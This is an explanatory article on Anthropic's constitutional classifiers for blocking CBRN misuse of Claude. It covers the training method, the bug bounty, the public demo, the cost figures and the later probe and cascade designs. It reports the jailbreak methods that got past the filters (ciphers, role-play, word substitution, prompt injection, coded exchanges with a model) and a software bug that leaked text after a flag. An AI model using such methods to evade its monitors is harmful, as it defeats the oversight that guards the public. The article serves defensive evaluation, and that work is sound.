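# Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the Claim of Robustness Against Universal Jailbreaks

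## What a universal jailbreak is and how the first classifiers work

Constitutional classifiers are filters that the AI company Anthropic runs around its Claude language models. They block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and they cut off answers that contain such help. Anthropic's researchers train the filters on artificial examples, which a language model writes from a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and claimed that it is practical enough for everyday use and can withstand universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on nearly every forbidden question in a field. Outsiders then tested the filters for months.

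### Why safety training leaves gaps

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give answers that its safeguards should prevent. In most models the main safeguard is safety training, which is further training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two explanations for why this works unevenly. The first is competing objectives. The model has also learned to continue text plausibly and to obey instructions, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would conflict with both. The second is mismatched generalization. A model learns far more skills from general training than safety training covers, so it may understand and answer a request in an unusual form that it never learned to refuse.

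Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by building attacks from each and trying them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then state-of-the-art models. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the prompts, including all 32 in a set drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming (attacks that a system's owner invites to find weaknesses). The failures on those 32 are more serious because safety training had targeted that sort of request. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not fix the problem, and that a safeguard has to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects. Otherwise an attacker can use an ability that the model has and the safeguard lacks.

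Safety training can also be shallow. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) argues that the training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer (tokens are the word fragments in which language models process text), so it does little to stop an answer that has begun without a refusal. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats this as a known property of current models. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as a "failure of invariance", meaning that the model stops refusing when the wording of a request changes but the intent stays the same.

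Anthropic's researchers had tried collecting successful attacks and training the model to refuse them. In their preliminary experiments, the refusals did not generalize reliably, for example from ordinary text to computer code. Sharma and colleagues also ran a sample of their red teamers' prompts against models with no filters. About 16% succeeded against a helpful-only model, which has no safety training, and about 14% against the normal, safety-trained model. The gap probably understates the general effect of safety training, because these prompts came from people trying to get past filters, who often changed the meaning of the question in the process. Those changes are also the likely reason so few prompts succeeded even against the helpful-only model.

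### The attack that matters most

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting strategy, possibly automated, that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in one field and draws out highly detailed, specific harmful information. Such attacks "effectively convert models into variants without any safeguards".

The definition of a universal jailbreak follows from a concern about "uplift", in which a model helps a person without scientific training carry out a process that would otherwise be out of reach. Such a person cannot check whether an answer is correct, so the attack has to produce reliable answers. It also has to work on nearly all of the questions that come up, because the process has many stages. The answers have to be specific, since general textbook knowledge will not get a novice through a laboratory procedure.

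The paper roughly estimates how much the safeguards help when a process has many stages. In its example, an attacker must complete fifty steps, with a 95% chance of success at each step given fully detailed help and 50% given half the detail. With an unguarded model, the attacker completes all fifty about 8% of the time. The safeguards are then assumed to leave 60% of the answers at full detail and reduce the other 40% to half, a deliberately generous estimate based on the most successful participant in the first red-teaming programme. The average chance per step drops only to 77%, but the chance of completing all fifty steps falls to $0.77^{50}$, or about two in a million. (Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction of 100,000-fold.) Most of this reduction comes from assuming that the steps are independent and equally hard. In practice, a person can ask again after a step fails, and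 real processes tend to have a few hard steps among many easy ones. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the model only as an illustration.

On the day of the announcement, the blogger Simon Willison (2025) published a post also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*. He was disappointed that the researchers had asked testers to find a single universal jailbreak, since an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still expose worrying gaps. The threat model is a decent defense of that goal if the attacker is a novice who needs help with everything, but a much weaker one if the attacker is a trained chemist who is missing two steps.

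Robustness to universal jailbreaks was one of three aims. The system also had to be practical, which meant using a manageable amount of computing, still showing answers as the model writes them, and refusing few harmless requests. Finally, it had to be flexible enough for developers to cover a new danger or style of attack without rebuilding it.

### From a list of rules to training data

The constitution lists content to block and content to allow. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives a short example in which the rules allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. The paper prints a full example that covers only chemical weapons. Its forbidden content ranges from acquiring the most tightly controlled chemicals to delivering them as a weapon, and includes ways around export and supplier checks. The list of permitted content is far longer. It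 includes cooking, batteries, school laboratory work and gardening advice and, more surprisingly, counterfeiting money and planning an assassination. Those last two are permitted because this filter is meant to detect only chemical weapons content. Other safeguards deal with crimes such as counterfeiting, and a filter that reacted to harmful content in general would be poor at detecting chemical weapons content.

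The classifiers' constitution is only a list of kinds of content. It is separate from the better-known *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude and which the company uses in training Claude itself. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announced the current version of that document.

The classifiers take their name from an older technique, Constitutional AI. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model trained only to be helpful and had it answer harmful prompts. The model then criticized each answer against one of roughly ten written principles and rewrote it, and the researchers trained a model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and those comparisons supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Nobody had to label outputs as harmful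 by hand. The classifiers borrow this way of turning plain-language rules into training data, but Sharma and colleagues use the data to train separate filters instead of the assistant itself. Anthropic can therefore edit the rules and retrain a filter when a new weakness turns up, without changing Claude.

A helpful-only model generates the examples, since a model that refuses could not write the forbidden text. It writes questions across all the categories, then both harmful and harmless answers to them. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, so another language model removes the refusals. An automated process then translates the examples into other languages, paraphrases them, varies the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and rewrites the text in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes making several of these changes at once. Each altered example keeps its original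 meaning and label. This augmentation addresses mismatched generalization fairly directly, because the classifier is trained on the unusual forms of text that ordinary safety training misses.

Automated red teaming adds a small number of harder cases to the training data. The researchers gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known kinds of attack and asked it for new ones, including long attacks spread over many turns. Many of these never drew an answer to the forbidden question, and training on them made the filters worse. The researchers therefore kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with what a helpful-only model says when asked directly. They balanced these with a nearly equal number of harmless questions on the same subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Where the researchers used the two groups, they made up less than 2% of the training data.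 The researchers left both out of the training data for a later set of chemical weapons filters, because the harmless questions were too close to the forbidden categories and added noise.

Last, the training set includes a large pool of harmless questions and answers from outside contractors. Anthropic did not use customer conversations for this.

The list of permitted content improves security as well as helping ordinary users. When Sharma and colleagues trained filters with and without the examples generated from it, keeping the contractors' pool in both cases, the examples improved robustness by over 40%. The likely reason is that they help the filter score harmless and harmful text differently. The filter blocks anything that scores above a threshold the developers choose. If it gives middling scores to both swimming-pool chemistry and nerve agents, a low threshold refuses pool owners,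 and a threshold high enough to spare them also lets attacks through. Better examples of permitted chemistry widen the gap between the two sets of scores, so the developers can block more attacks for the same number of wrongful refusals.

### The input classifier and the output classifier

Both filters are language models, which fits the advice that a safeguard should keep pace with the model it protects. For the prototype, the researchers adapted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet; they later used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to reduce computation. The filters worked best when built from a model that had completed general training but had not yet been trained as an assistant. Safety training teaches a model a broader definition of harm, in which, for example, every discussion of explosives is suspect, and this interferes with applying the constitution's narrower one.

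The input classifier processes only the user's text. A template places that text inside a description of the task and ends with an unfinished verdict. The classifier completes the verdict by predicting the next token, which is what language models already do best. It learns to block forbidden subjects and also attempts to set up a code or cipher with the model, whatever the message says, because an answer in code could get past the output classifier.

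The output classifier processes only the model's answer, and it has to work while the answer is still appearing. It therefore uses a value head, a small added layer that converts the network's internal state at each token into one number, the logit $z$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes this into a score between 0 and 1. In the paper's comparison the next-token format beat the value head for both filters, though by less for outputs, and the researchers accepted the loss there because a value head makes it simpler to check an answer as it streams. They train it to minimize

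$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

Here $t_{1:T}$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, and the label $y$ is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The term $p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})$ is the predicted probability, given only the first $T'$ tokens, that the complete answer will be harmful. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is binary cross-entropy, which is $-\log p$ for a harmful answer and $-\log(1-p)$ for a harmless one, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which acts as a regularizer to limit overfitting, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight.

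The sum compares every prefix with the label of the finished text, which may not fit the prefix. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers with the same innocent opening, only one of which later turns harmful. The loss pushes the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful.

There are two natural ways to get $p$ from the scores. One is to use the score at the current token. The other is to use the running maximum, the highest score so far, and this matches what happens in use. Once a score crosses the threshold, the system stops the stream, and the user never gets the rest. A lower score further on cannot reverse that, because the system treats everything after the stop as harmful and withholds it. What counts, then, is whether any token ever crossed the line. Take an invented answer of four tokens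 and a threshold of 0.5:

| Token | Score at this token | Running maximum | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | stream continues |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | stream continues |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.64 | stream stops |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.64 | user never sees it |

If the system checks each token before displaying it, the user sees only the first two tokens. The fourth score matters only in training, where the classifier processes complete answers. If this answer is harmless, the fourth token's own score gives a loss of $-\ln(1-0.40)$, about 0.51. Using the running maximum raises that loss to $-\ln(1-0.64)$, about 1.02, and the correction goes back to the third token, where the false alarm would have cut off the answer. The classifier therefore learns to raise its score only when the text justifies it.

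The drawback is that only the highest-scoring token receives any correction, and this can make training unstable, especially early on. Sharma and colleagues therefore blend the two:

$$p = (1-\omega)\cdot\sigma(z_{T'}) + \omega\cdot\max_{\tau \le T'}\sigma(z_\tau)$$

where $z_\tau$ is the logit at token $\tau$. The weight $\omega$ starts at 0, so that every token gets its own correction, and rises steadily to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training. Halfway through that shift, the fourth token in the example would count as 0.52.

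A filter that stops an answer midway may still stop it too late. The researchers checked this on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. When the output classifier blocked an answer, they cut it off at the token where the classifier's score first crossed the threshold. In 117 cases, the text before the cut already contained harmful information.

### Layers with holes in them

Sharma and colleagues do not expect either filter to be perfect. They use the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which every layer of protection has holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up. The layers here are Claude's own refusals, the input classifier and the output classifier. If each let through one attack in ten, and their failures were unrelated, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. But attackers look for inputs that defeat all the layers at once, so the true rate is bound to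 be higher than this calculation suggests.

Anthropic has continued to add safeguards. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which Claude writes a brief safety assessment of the conversation after each response. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because Claude writes the assessment after responding, it helps Anthropic find misuse but does not block the response.

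By design, neither of the first two classifiers processed the whole exchange, so an answer that was harmful only in light of the question could pass the output classifier unless the input classifier had caught the question. Anthropic later replaced the pair with exchange classifiers, which process the question and answer together, and with probes of the model's internal activity, which take little compute.

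## The first tests: bug bounty, automated evaluation and public demo, to February 2025

Anthropic tested the input and output filters with a paid contest for invited attackers, an automated evaluation using prepared attacks, and a one-week public demo. The tested systems differed, which matters because the filters that withstood the contest were far too strict for ordinary use. News reports confused the tests almost immediately. VentureBeat, for instance, attributed the automated evaluation's result to the contest's prototype.

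| | Bug bounty | Automated evaluation | Public demo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | strict prototype, adapted from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | later version, adapted from Claude 3.5 Haiku | chemical weapons version, unchanged all week |
| Subject | CBRN, ten questions | chemical weapons, ten questions | chemical weapons, eight questions |
| Attackers | 183 active people, two months | 10,000 prepared prompts | 339 people, one week |
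| Outcome | no report answered all ten | success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% | four entrants passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak |

### The HackerOne bounty

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Anthropic ran its bounty through HackerOne, a company that organizes such programmes, and received 800 applications. Claude 3 Opus scored the applicants for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people, including academics, experienced red teamers and newcomers. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times.

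The participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten CBRN questions. Anthropic told them how the system worked and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions the model answered. It paid $95,000 in total.

The researchers used rubrics to decide what counted as an answer. For each question, they had a helpful-only model respond and listed the key points that its answers usually contained. A language model then checked how many of those points an attacker's answer covered. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average for the helpful-only answers. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

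The "thousands of hours" in the paper's title are an estimate. The researchers divided time into fixed blocks and counted a participant as working during any block in which they sent a query. They chose the block length so that the results matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey, though they note that people may overstate their hours. This gave 4,720 hours, or about 26 per active participant, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000" in the abstract comes from the low end of that range.

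Participants submitted 113 reports. The researchers set aside 28, mostly as not applicable or on the wrong subject, and graded the other 85. No report answered all ten questions at half the detail of a helpful-only model, although nine answered more than six. At full detail, the best report answered five questions, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. The maximum of five answers per participant given in SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025), a reprint from MIT Technology Review, is correct only for single reports at full detail.

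Whether these results show "no universal jailbreak" depends on how many questions a jailbreak must answer and in how much detail. The contest required answers to all ten questions, while the paper's definition requires only the vast majority. A report that answered nine at half detail would have failed the contest but come close to meeting the definition. The result at full detail supports the researchers' conclusion, since the definition also requires highly detailed answers. A slightly easier list of questions could also have changed the headline result, because only four reports answered the hardest question at half detail, while more than 30 answered the easiest.

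One report initially looked like a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and they did not count it. Excluding it is fair if the aim is to test whether the classifier recognizes harmful text, but a real attacker would still have received the text. The researchers concluded that red teaming must also cover the surrounding software.

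The most successful reports mostly exploited the grading. Some participants replaced the revealing words in a question with harmless or vaguer ones, and others elicited very long answers that scored points by their length. The researchers examined such answers by hand and found that many contained the right keywords without the context someone would need to act on them. None of the successful attacks used the established universal jailbreaks that work on unfiltered models while keeping the harmful intent explicit.

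The scores therefore probably overstate how much dangerous help the model gave. The contest is also a weaker test of what a determined attacker could do, because participants earned their money once they reached the half-detail threshold, and anyone who got there with a padded answer had little reason to look for a better attack.

The biggest reservation is that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. Stopping attacks is much easier for a filter that can also refuse that much ordinary traffic. Alex Robey, a jailbreak researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who took part in the bounty, told MIT Technology Review that the system would "frequently refuse to answer basic, non-malicious questions" about biology and chemistry. Robey still thought the approach was at the frontier of the field.

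Sharma and colleagues tried to close this gap by testing a random tenth of the bounty prompts on other set-ups. Adding the input classifier cut the success rate from 14% with safety training alone to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. Newer filters did better still on the same prompts while refusing only about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. These results are encouraging, but the participants had shaped their attacks around the prototype's weaknesses and had no chance to look for weaknesses in the newer filters.

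### The automated evaluation

The best-known result, a drop in the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%, came from a different set of filters. The researchers adapted these from Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained them only on chemical weapons rules, and used them to guard the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Sharma and colleagues built the attacks by combining methods from the research literature, methods found by Anthropic's red teamers, and changes to the text such as translation. They dropped any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. Anthropic's announcement gives the total as 10,000 prompts. In the paper, they describe the attacks as held-out and count 5,681 attempts that used methods absent from the filters' training data.

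The bar for success was lower than in the bounty. An answer had to cover only a quarter of the topics in an answer from a helpful-only model, including at least two distinct harmful topics, and another model had to confirm that it addressed the original question. The 4.4% therefore includes fairly thin answers. No single way of altering the text got all ten questions answered. The researchers also tried three set-ups that used an ordinary Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions as the filter, and the trained filters beat all three on robustness, refusals and cost.

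Two features of the design make the result look better. First, the researchers chose the blocking thresholds that caught the most attacks in this same dataset, subject to limits on wrongful refusals. Tuning on the test data is normally a serious fault, but they set only two thresholds using thousands of attacks, so the effect is probably small. Second, and more seriously, the attacks were fixed in advance. Some targeted classifiers specifically, but no attacker could see a prompt fail, work out why and try again. The evaluation therefore measures how many known and foreseeable attacks still get through, but gives little idea of how long a persistent person would need to find a new attack that works.

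The filters added few refusals on average, raising the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. Anthropic describes the increase as not statistically significant. Adding filters can only add refusals, so the uncertainty is about how many they add, and the result does not mean the increase was zero.

The filters affected people asking about chemistry more than the average user. The researchers ran the filters on 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Claude itself refused 3.6% of these, and the filters blocked another 3.4%, nearly doubling the total. That increase is about nine times the average on Claude.ai. The filters also wrongly blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test.

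Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so Sharma and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as models improve. With these filters, though, a working chemist would have run into such mistakes much more often than the average user.

### Where the 23.7% comes from

The researchers put the extra computing cost at 23.7%. They estimated it from token prices, and the calculation is easy to repeat. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges, the average input was 19,323 tokens long and the average answer 607. The inputs are long because they include everything the model has to process before answering. Willison's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* lists the smaller Haiku model at $0.80 and $4.

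| Work in an average exchange | Tokens | Price per million | Cost in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the input | 19,323 | $3.00 | 5.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the answer | 607 | $15.00 | 0.91 |
| Input classifier reads the input | 19,323 | $0.80 | 1.55 |
| Output classifier reads the answer | 607 | $0.80 | 0.05 |

The input classifier also writes a one-token verdict at negligible cost. The filters cost about 1.59 cents and the guarded model 6.71 cents, a ratio of 23.8%, within a tenth of a percentage point of the published figure. Willison (2024) noted in *Claude 3.5 Haiku price drops by 20%* that the smaller model had cost $1 and $5 until that December. At those prices, the overhead would have been 29.7%.

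The input classifier accounts for about 97% of the filters' overhead. The output classifier adds little, even though it follows the answer token by token, because answers are short compared with inputs and reading a token takes far fewer resources than writing one. By the same calculation, filters the size of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, like those in the bounty, would have an overhead of about 89%.

This estimate uses prices as a proxy for computing power. It also assumes that Anthropic stores the classifiers' fixed instructions instead of reprocessing them each time, and that the output classifier checks complete answers. The percentage would change with a different pair of models or a different mix of long and short inputs.

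### The public demo

Anthropic announced the method on 3 February 2025. The same day, it put a filtered version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online and invited people to jailbreak it. The demo had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Claude graded each answer by comparing it with one from a model without safeguards.

When the demo closed on 10 February, 339 participants had spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. A chart in Anthropic's 13 February update also shows 339 people passing the first level, so the participant count probably excludes anyone who tried the demo but did not pass that level.

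Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. On 9 February, Anthropic's Jan Leike announced that someone had done it, but that a universal jailbreak "has yet to be found" (The Decoder, 2025). Anthropic then found on review that four entrants had passed every level on the sixth and seventh days. It judged that one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had used a universal jailbreak.

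Anthropic called another entry borderline. Its jailbreak needed substantial changes for some questions, and for the last one the attacker had to supply parts of the answer, so it would be of little use to a novice who does not know the answer. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the other two entrants combined several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four entrants $55,000 in total.

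The successful methods included ciphers, role-play, replacing revealing words with harmless ones, and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text that a model processes. Yuekang Li, a jailbreak researcher at the University of New South Wales, had warned in the MIT Technology Review article on the day of the launch that a capable model could get past the filters by exchanging coded messages with a user. The demo showed gaps in the input classifier's training against such codes.

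Anthropic gives two reasons why the demo was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions, which is slow and difficult. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although normally it could watch for accounts that repeatedly trigger them, investigate, and retrain the filters.

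Both points are sound, but neither shows how much harder a real attack would be. A trained chemist could judge many answers without a grader, and real attackers have more than a week. Anthropic can patch only the attacks it notices, and the most worrying attack is one that no longer sets off the filters once its author has perfected it.

Mrinank Sharma, who led the work, had told MIT Technology Review, "We're not saying the system is bulletproof", and suggested judging it by how much effort a jailbreak takes. By that standard the filters did fairly well. Although participants eventually defeated them, the demo is better evidence than the bounty of how the filters handle persistent attackers, because it let many people attack a fixed system and get quick feedback.

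### Complaints about the contest

The demo offered no money at first. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quoted a Twitter user who complained that the community was doing Anthropic's work "with no reward". On 5 February Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. All the successes came after that, though participants may have just needed the extra days.

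VentureBeat reported that a fault in the interface let people, including the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator, advance without jailbreaking anything. The grader also refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found on review that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run, and it regraded the two participants who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth.

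Pliny later raised these problems on Latent Space's podcast *Jailbreaking AGI*, and also accused Anthropic of changing the criteria for success and keeping the resulting data to itself. Pliny had sat out the prize contest partly for that reason. The problems seem too small to change the outcome. The objection about data is harder to dismiss, because outsiders cannot check which attacks Anthropic counted as universal.

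On the first day of the demo, Simon Willison pasted its opening question, about precautions for handling a nerve agent, into R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 answered confidently and added a disclaimer. For a question like that one, filters on Claude do little to stop anyone willing to use another model.

### What one universal jailbreak does to the uplift estimate

The demo is also relevant to the paper's fifty-step example, in which the safeguards lower the average chance of success per step from 0.95 to 0.77. Over fifty steps, this cuts the chance of finishing by a factor of $(0.95/0.77)^{50}$, or about 36,000. The paper's median factor of 100,000 can easily differ from this ratio of averages, because a few lucky runs with mostly full answers raise the average chance of success.

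Both numbers assume independent steps, but a universal jailbreak violates this assumption because the same method works on nearly every question. In the extreme case, an attacker has a 60% chance of having a method that gets full detail at all fifty steps, and otherwise gets half detail at all of them. The average chance at any single step is still 0.77. But the chance of finishing is about $0.6 \times 0.95^{50}$, or 4.6%, compared with 7.7% for someone with an unguarded model, so the protection falls from a factor of 36,000 to less than two.

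The large number therefore applies only to attackers who have to obtain each answer separately. Defending against the method that Ismailov and Asanova found would depend on how quickly Anthropic could notice it and retrain the filters.

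## The second generation: lower cost and fewer refusals, 2025 to January 2026

Anthropic put the classifiers into everyday use on 22 May 2025, about three months after the public demo closed, when it released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, requires these protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic science background obtain or use CBRN weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out, so it applied the protections as a precaution.

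### The classifiers in production

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the classifiers as "central" to the new safeguards. At first they covered only biological weapons. Slower, more powerful classifiers also searched past conversations for jailbreaks, and outside firms watched forums and black markets for new ones. Anthropic kept a bug bounty open and exempted some vetted organizations whose legitimate work the classifiers would have blocked.

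The production filters were smaller than those in the February demo, and Anthropic aimed for fewer wrongful refusals. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) warned that the new filters might therefore be less robust. They blocked 98.3% of recorded attacks from the first bug bounty, compared with 93.1% for the old prototype. However, that test used a fixed set of attacks, and new red teaming found a small number of jailbreaks, all of which Anthropic said it could patch.

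Anthropic's policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, which Anthropic interpreted as significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm. It did not promise to eliminate universal jailbreaks, but expected highly effective, publicly known ones to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This fairly modest target depends on fixing jailbreaks quickly.

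Anthropic tested quick repairs on about 16,000 prompts from the first bounty. It split them by date, had a language model write variations on the earlier attacks, and trained a classifier on the results. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation an hour or two, though deploying a new filter could take days. The repair also increased the share of graduate-level biology questions wrongly blocked in one test set from 17.9% to 21.5%. All the attacks came from one contest, so the later ones probably resembled the earlier ones more than a truly new attack would.

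Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, also tested the classifiers. They had access to unfiltered models and the classifiers' scores, and found several universal jailbreaks. One of these led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just fixing that one vulnerability, according to the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The US standards agency, NIST, confirmed the joint testing in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025).

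In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every company's system it had tested, though finding them took more work than before. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. The institute's experts needed ten minutes to break one and more than seven hours to break the other.

### Reading the whole exchange

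Each of the two original filters checked only one side of the conversation, so they could miss content that was recognizably harmful only when both sides were read together. To address this, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., January 2026) replaced them with a single exchange classifier that checks both.

The exchange classifier checks the user's text first. It then checks the answer in small batches as Claude writes it, reusing its stored work on the earlier text. The researchers found that their existing input classifier could do this job without any special training. But it needed about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, because a model the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, rather than a smaller one, now had to read the answers.

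### Sending only suspicious traffic to the expensive filter

The next change was a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a better classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute but does not interrupt the user, so the researchers could set the first classifier to flag exchanges on weak evidence. With that setting, it caught the vast majority of the attacks in their red-teaming data and passed on about 10% of ordinary traffic.

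The first-stage classifier was about a third of the size of the second, which the researchers adapted from Claude Haiku 4.5, and used about a third of the compute. If the second classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange, screening 100 exchanges takes about 33 units and rechecking ten of them takes another 10, so the first stage accounts for about 77% of the total. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but much of that reduction came from newer models and more efficient software. The updated second-stage classifier alone would have cut compute threefold.

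Any large further saving had to come from the first stage.

### Probing Claude's own activations

While Claude processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Claude has to compute these anyway. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p(\text{harmful} \mid x_{1:t}) = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

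Here $x_{1:t}$ is the exchange up to token $t$, $\psi_t$ holds the activations from all layers at that token, and $W$ and $b$ are the weights and offset that the probe learns. As in the first output classifier, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and the sum inside it is the logit. For a mid-sized open model, the probe takes a few hundred thousand arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

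A probe this simple is jumpy. One odd token can produce a high score, and a single high score is enough to cut off an answer. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\left(W^\top \psi_{t-k} + b\right)$$

Suppose one token has a logit of 8 and the 15 before it have logits of −4. That token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average logit is −3.25, which gives less than 4%. A harmful passage should keep the logits high for many tokens, so averaging does little to lower its score. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

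The other change to training deals with harmless openings. The first output classifier's loss pushed up the score for an innocent opening whenever the text later turned harmful, and an ordinary loss would do the same to the probe. The researchers' solution is to weight each position by how harmful the probe thinks the text is at that point:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

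The label $y$ and the binary cross-entropy loss are the same as for the first output classifier. The temperature $\tau$, which the researchers set to 1, controls how sharply the weights favour the highest scores. As an illustration, take an exchange with only three positions, where the averaged logits are −4, −4 and 3:

| The exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
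| turns harmful at the end, so the late alarm is right | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| is harmless throughout, so the late alarm is wrong | 1.03 | 3.04 |

With equal weights, training penalizes the probe more for the correct behaviour in the first row than for the false alarm in the second. The softmax weights reverse this. They always add up to one, so training still corrects the probe when it misses a harmful exchange by giving every position a low score, and most of the correction goes to the position with the highest score.

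This loss also avoids the main drawback of the first output classifier's running maximum, which corrected only the highest-scoring token. It performed better than both the plain running maximum and the blended version in the researchers' comparison.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work wasn't used in training. It let through fewer successful attacks than the cascade's small first-stage classifier and nearly matched the one adapted from Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining the two external classifiers, because the probe's scores were less correlated with theirs. The researchers chose the best mixture using the test data, but this probably inflated the result very little, since an equal mixture did almost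 as well.

The UK AI Security Institute points out that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a coded conversation and the weaker model monitoring it does not. A probe should narrow that gap because it works from the guarded model's own processing. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's January 2026 announcement, goes further, stating that attackers will find Claude's internal states much harder to manipulate than its answers. That is plausible, but Cunningham and colleagues did not test it separately, and their human testers attacked only the complete system.

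In that system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe screens everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier adapted from Haiku 4.5. The final score for those exchanges is

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55 \cdot z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45 \cdot z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Either part can overrule the other if its score is extreme enough. For example, a probe logit of 2 and a classifier logit of −3 combine to −0.25, which leans slightly towards harmless. In the units used for the cascade, 100 exchanges now take about 5.5 units of compute instead of 43, close to the eightfold saving the researchers report.

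### How the four systems compare

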